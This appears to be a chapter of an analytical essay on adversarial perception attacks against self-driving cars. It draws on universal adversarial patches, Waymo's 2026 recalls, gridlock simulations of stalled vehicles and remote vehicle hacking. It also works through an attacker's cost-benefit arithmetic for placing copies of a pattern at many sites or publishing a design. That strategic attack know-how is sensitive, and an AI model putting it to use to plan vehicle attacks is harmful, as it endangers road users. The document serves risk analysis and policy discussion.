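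Prison can't deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, although arresting him beforehand would stop him. A perception attack is attractive to a terrorist who wants to survive because he can leave an object by the road and escape. He would then have to live with the risk of capture, so the threat of prison has some power to deter him. A long sentence may still mean little to someone who was prepared to kill for a cause.

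Foreign states are almost beyond the reach of criminal law. In wartime they may lawfully deceive an enemy's military vehicles. In peacetime a court can imprison an agent caught altering signs, but not the government that sent him. That government may fear sanctions or retaliation, but only if investigators can trace the attack to it.

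## Whether one attack could affect every vehicle running the same model

A fleet of four thousand cars running the same model might all make the same mistake at the same junction, which human drivers rarely do. If so, an attacker could spread the cost of crafting an attack over far more victims than one site supplies. People who warn that one attack could affect every vehicle may mean any of three things, and they often conflate them.

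| Claim | What the attacker has to do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One object fools every matching vehicle that passes | Place one object | Traffic at the site and the time until someone removes the object |
| One design works in many places | Place a copy at each site, or persuade others to | Labour, arrests and the operator's response |
| One remote intrusion reaches the whole fleet at once | Break into the vehicles or the computers that manage them | Digital defences |

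A sticker on a sign in Phoenix does not affect a car in Atlanta. Only a remote intrusion works without someone going to the roadside, and that is ordinary hacking rather than a perception attack.

The claims about objects and copied designs depend on four conditions. The vehicles must share a model and sensors. The error must recur in different light, from different angles and on different versions of the hardware. Someone must place the copies, and the operator must not respond before the copies take effect.

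### What "universal" meant in 2017

The idea of a design that strangers could share goes back at least to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They made a printable sticker that caused image classifiers, which give each picture a single label, to report a toaster. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues pointed out that other attackers could download and print such a patch.

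Earlier adversarial examples usually altered one particular image. Brown and colleagues instead optimised a patch for its average effect over many images, placing it at random positions, sizes and rotations. The patch was universal in that it worked in almost any scene, so the attacker didn't need to know what else would be in view.

"Adversarial Patch" calls its patches universal because they can be used in any scene, which is different from working on any model. The paper describes one version of the patch trained on five well-known classifiers together, and another trained on four of them and tested on the fifth to see how well the method transferred. A printed patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model had not been used, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. A sign 50 metres ahead fills very little of a car's camera image.

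A classifier also has to choose one label, so a conspicuous sticker can keep it from labeling the banana. Brown and colleagues expected a detection model, the kind a car uses, to detect a toaster where the patch was without changing what it detected elsewhere in the scene. Their patch is therefore a much better precedent for appearing attacks than for hiding a stop sign. The patterns that other researchers later designed to hide signs mostly failed on commercial cars.

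### The monoculture argument

A second source of the claim is an argument about office computers. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to security because so many machines shared the same weaknesses. They compared this to farming, where one disease can ruin a field of identical plants, and wrote that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*).

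Critics replied that popularity was the real cause. In *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg argued that attackers would target any widely used system, and recalled that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was larger. Geer did not dispute that Microsoft's rivals could be just as vulnerable, and said that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

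Robotaxis running the same model share the same weakness, but one that misreads a sign doesn't pass the error to the others. Somebody has to expose each car to the pattern that causes the error. Among computers or plants, a single failure can cascade because one can infect another.

A shared model also does less for the attacker's average result than it might seem. Suppose 600 vehicles will pass an object, and a pattern has a 10% chance of working on any given model but always works on a model it fools. If all 600 run one model, the attacker has a 10% chance of fooling every vehicle and a 90% chance of fooling none. If they are split equally among ten unrelated models, he still expects to fool 60 on average, but his chance of fooling at least some of them is

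1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

An attacker who needs only one success and can't test beforehand should therefore prefer a fleet that runs a mixture of models. A fleet running a single model is better for an attacker who can test, because he can discard patterns until one works, and that pattern then fools 600 vehicles instead of 60. This plan is realistic if he can hire the car, but testing on a robotaxi means doing it in front of the operator's cameras.

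### A fault that a whole fleet shared

Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 is the best public evidence that a fleet can share one fault, though it involved no attacker. The company described what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The table adds the later events from Rivers and from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

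| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them, and restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee met and restricted freeway driving again |
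| 8 June | Waymo decided on a recall |
| 16 June | It began installing new software |
| 25 June | It began to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents involving closed lanes |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

Waymo restricted the cars a day after the Bay Area incidents. The new software reached the last car 42 days after those incidents and 79 days after the first incident in Phoenix. Installing it took only 13 days. Waymo spent most of the time finding the cause and deciding what to do about it.

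The software did not fully solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and at the end of the month Rivers reported that the company was still working on a fix.

Waymo's other recalls show the same gap between restricting a fleet and repairing it. In April 2026 a driverless car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane. Quartz (2026) dates the incident to 20 April, and NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had updated maps and tighter weather limits by the same day. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. Its December 2025 recall covered cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again too soon. Every affected car had new software by the time Waymo filed that recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

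The construction recall is weaker evidence about perception attacks than it first appears. Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect, meaning that they all ran the faulty software. They would not necessarily all have driven into the same closure. Seven cars did so on 18 May, in an area where Waymo has over 1,200. The filing does not give the number of cars that met the same cones and behaved correctly, which an attacker would need to estimate *s*, the chance of success per pass.

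The fault was also not purely one of perception. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software's priorities were at fault, a car could have detected every cone and still made the wrong choice.

For most attackers, the operator's fast restriction on where its cars drive matters more than the slow repair. A fraudster who depends on cars passing his altered sign could lose all of them the next day, even if nobody yet understood the pattern. A rival or a protester might be delighted, however, because the operator would have withdrawn its service from many more roads than he had tampered with.

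### Who shares a model

Vehicles in one operator's fleet are the most alike. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and knows what software each one has, which is how it determined the scope of the recalls. Its fleet is not quite uniform, however. Rivers notes that the November recalls covered both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, which have different sensors. Waymo evidently considered both generations at risk from the closed-lane fault, so a software fault can persist after the hardware changes. An adversarial pattern may be less likely to work on both generations, because its effect depends on exactly how a camera records it and how one model processes the image.

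Privately owned cars vary more, even within a brand, as Kyle Paul's painted-wall test of an older and a newer Tesla showed. Owners also install updates at different times. Winkelman and colleagues suggest that an owner who rejects an important security update could be liable if a hacker exploits the weakness, but some owners may still not install it. Old software helps an attacker because the same pattern keeps working on it, but fewer cars will run it each year.

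Different carmakers can also use the same model. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance chips and software to dozens of carmakers, has supplied systems for more than 200 million vehicles. An attacker who fooled its software might affect several brands at once. But those vehicles span many years and several generations of chip, and each carmaker chooses its own cameras and decides how its cars respond to a detected sign.

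In McAfee's experiment with tape on a speed-limit sign, 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera system misread the sign, but a later system from the same supplier read it correctly. An attacker would therefore need to know which generation of the system each car had, not just who supplied it. He could find that out for an ordinary car much more easily than he could learn anything about a Waymo.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether one pattern works on different commercial cars, and neither of their two successful patterns worked on another model. But they did not test several cars of the same model, and they tested only in bright sunlight, between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. A pattern that succeeds three times out of three in those conditions could succeed on every identical car in the country, or it could fail on the same car at dusk. It is plausible that one object could fool every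 matching vehicle for some cars, but this is unproven for any of them.

### One design at many sites

Suppose the pattern does work, and the attacker puts copies at *k* sites. His chance of escaping punishment at one site is 1 − q, so if the sites are independent, his chance of escaping at all of them is (1 − q)^k, and

chance of being caught = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With a 5% chance at each of 20 sites, this comes to about 64%. (Adding up 5% twenty times would give 100%, which is wrong because he can be lucky twenty times in a row.) If the courts punish the whole campaign once, the attacker's sum becomes

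expected gain = k × (N × s × V − placement cost) − crafting cost − [1 − (1 − q)^k] × F

The other numbers can come from the example of the altered sign in Los Angeles. At each site, 600 passes with a 1% chance of success give six expected successes. Crafting the attack costs $13,200, and placing it costs $300 per site. The table uses a 5% chance of punishment per site and compares a punishment worth $20,000 for the whole campaign with one worth $20,000 for each site.

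| Sites | Chance of being caught | Break-even value per success, $20,000 in total | Break-even value per success, $20,000 per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $2,420 | $2,420 |
| 5 | 23% | $640 | $1,240 |
| 20 | 64% | $270 | $2,300 |
| 100 | 99% | $105 | $3,390 |

If the punishment is fixed, the attacker does better by adding sites, because once he is likely to be caught anyway, each new site adds successes and hardly any expected penalty. If the punishment grows with the number of sites, the best campaign is small. With these figures it has four sites, and by the twentieth the attacker has lost nearly all the benefit of spreading the crafting cost across sites. Real sentencing probably falls between the two.

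The table assumes that the attacker can finish the campaign even if the police catch him at the second site, which favors him. If an arrest stops him, someone who plans 20 sites will reach only about 13 on average, and the break-even value under the fixed punishment rises from $270 to about $390.

It also assumes that each site lasts three days regardless of what happens at the others, but Waymo could recognise a pattern in identical hard stops at 20 places. Even if all the copies went up on the same morning, a restriction a day later would cut the successes from six per site to two, and the break-even value would be about $800. Investigators could also link identical stickers, so *q* probably rises with each copy they find.

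### When strangers place the copies

Publishing the design changes who bears these costs. The author pays for crafting, and each stranger pays only for his own placement and faces only his own risk of arrest. With the same figures, a copier breaks even at

($300 + 0.05 × $20,000) ÷ 6 ≈ $217 per success

compared with about $2,420 for someone who starts from nothing. The chance that somebody gets caught still rises with the number of sites, but the author may never go near one. His own risk depends on whether publishing the design is a crime and whether investigators can trace it to him.

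An attacker who publishes his method also can't control who profits from it. A fraudster earns nothing when a stranger in another city uses it to make a Waymo brake, and an extortionist can't offer to stop attacks by people he has never met. Publication makes sense mainly for someone who wants disruption or attention, such as a protester, or for a short seller, who profits when the shares fall.

People copy attacks on particular car models. In 2022, TikTok videos showed how to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked an immobiliser, a device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. The regulator linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. In February 2023 the two companies began offering free software updates, which they planned to extend to about 8.3 million vehicles, but owners had to bring their cars in to have the updates installed.

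Every premise of the copied-design claim held in that case. The cars shared a weakness, the method worked in any weather, thousands of strangers were willing to use it, and the fix was slow. The thieves also got a car immediately. Someone who prints a sticker that a stranger designed gets at most a robotaxi that misbehaves after he has left, and he can't check that his copy works without staying to watch. A slight printing error could ruin it. If the copies succeeded on only 0.2% of passes, the copier's break-even value would be over $1,000.

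Putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco met the same conditions better than any sticker has, and anyone who copied the tactic could see at once that it had worked because the car stalled. Waymo's engineers would see a published pattern as soon as potential copiers did, and could test it on their own cars that day.

### How many stalled cars would gridlock a city

Some of the alarm about shared models concerns cities, and the best-known numbers on that risk come from work on remote hacking. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of a hacker suddenly disabling many cars in Manhattan, but did not consider how the hacker would do it.

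Their model depends on geometry. Stalled cars block a road completely if they happen to stand roughly side by side in every lane, leaving no gap for others to weave through. On a one-kilometre stretch with two lanes, two randomly placed cars in neighbouring lanes are close enough to do this, within 14 metres of each other, about 2.8% of the time. With six stalled cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, so the chance of a blockage is

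1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 ≈ 64%

Vivek and colleagues estimate it at about 60%. They checked the formula against simulated traffic and government data on real drivers' positions, then applied it to every street on a map of Manhattan.

At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and people could no longer travel between them. That density is around a tenth of what the streets can hold, or 30% of all vehicles in moderately busy traffic. Georgia Tech's press release *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) puts the rush-hour threshold at 20% of cars, and adds that stalling half as many would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

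The road network as a whole stayed connected when fewer than about 2,500 cars stalled, but local disruption could still be serious. In one run, 2,500 stalled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

Robotaxis are far from these numbers. Waymo has 4,488 vehicles nationwide, spread over 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It would have to send more than half of them to Manhattan to reach 2,500. If Manhattan, which covers about 59 square kilometres, had as many Waymos per square kilometre as Los Angeles, it would have about 170.

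A perception attack would struggle to stall even those at the same time. About 200 Waymos a day use one approach to the busy Los Angeles junction. If every one of them stalled there for ten minutes, the average number stuck at any moment would be

200 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 1.4

To keep 2,500 cars stalled at once, an attacker would need about 1,800 such sites and a pattern that worked every time. Causing citywide gridlock would require remote access or many accomplices.

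Fewer stalled cars than the threshold can still disrupt traffic. Vivek and colleagues also ran simulations in which queues had time to build up behind stalled cars, and traffic slowed well before the network broke apart. San Francisco's power cut showed that far fewer robotaxis can cause gridlock at particular junctions. An attacker who wants to block one street doesn't need many vehicles to be running the same model.

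### Remote access and the connected-vehicle rule

An attacker who can reach vehicles over the internet avoids almost every limit on roadside attacks. They don't have to pay to place anything at each site, don't depend on traffic, and can choose when to attack, such as at rush hour. The intrusion may be expensive to develop, but one success can give access to the whole fleet. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut the power of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while a journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

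One attack could disable many cars if they share software. Vivek and colleagues estimated that Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. A rush-hour attack that disabled all the cars from any one of these manufacturers would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, and with two manufacturers the chance would exceed 95%. Vivek and colleagues proposed dividing connected cars among separate networks, a remedy similar to the one Geer and colleagues wanted for computers. If 20 networks each served 5% of the connected cars, an intruder who got into one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network.

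Winkelman and colleagues warned that the losses from a large attack could exceed what insurers can cover. They suggested that the government might have to act as a backstop, as it did for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce addressed one possible source of such an attack with a rule banning connected passenger vehicles that contain certain technology from companies linked to China or Russia. The ban applies from model year 2027 to software that lets a car communicate with the outside world or drive without human supervision, and from model year 2030 to communications hardware. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that in an extreme case a foreign adversary could shut down or take control of all its vehicles in the United States at once.

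The rule fits that threat fairly well, because a government that can give orders to a supplier may not need to break in. It does less against criminals who find the kind of flaw in American software that Miller and Valasek found, and it does not divide any carmaker's fleet into separate networks. It also doesn't protect against stickers on signs, since a camera can misread a sign whichever country its software comes from.
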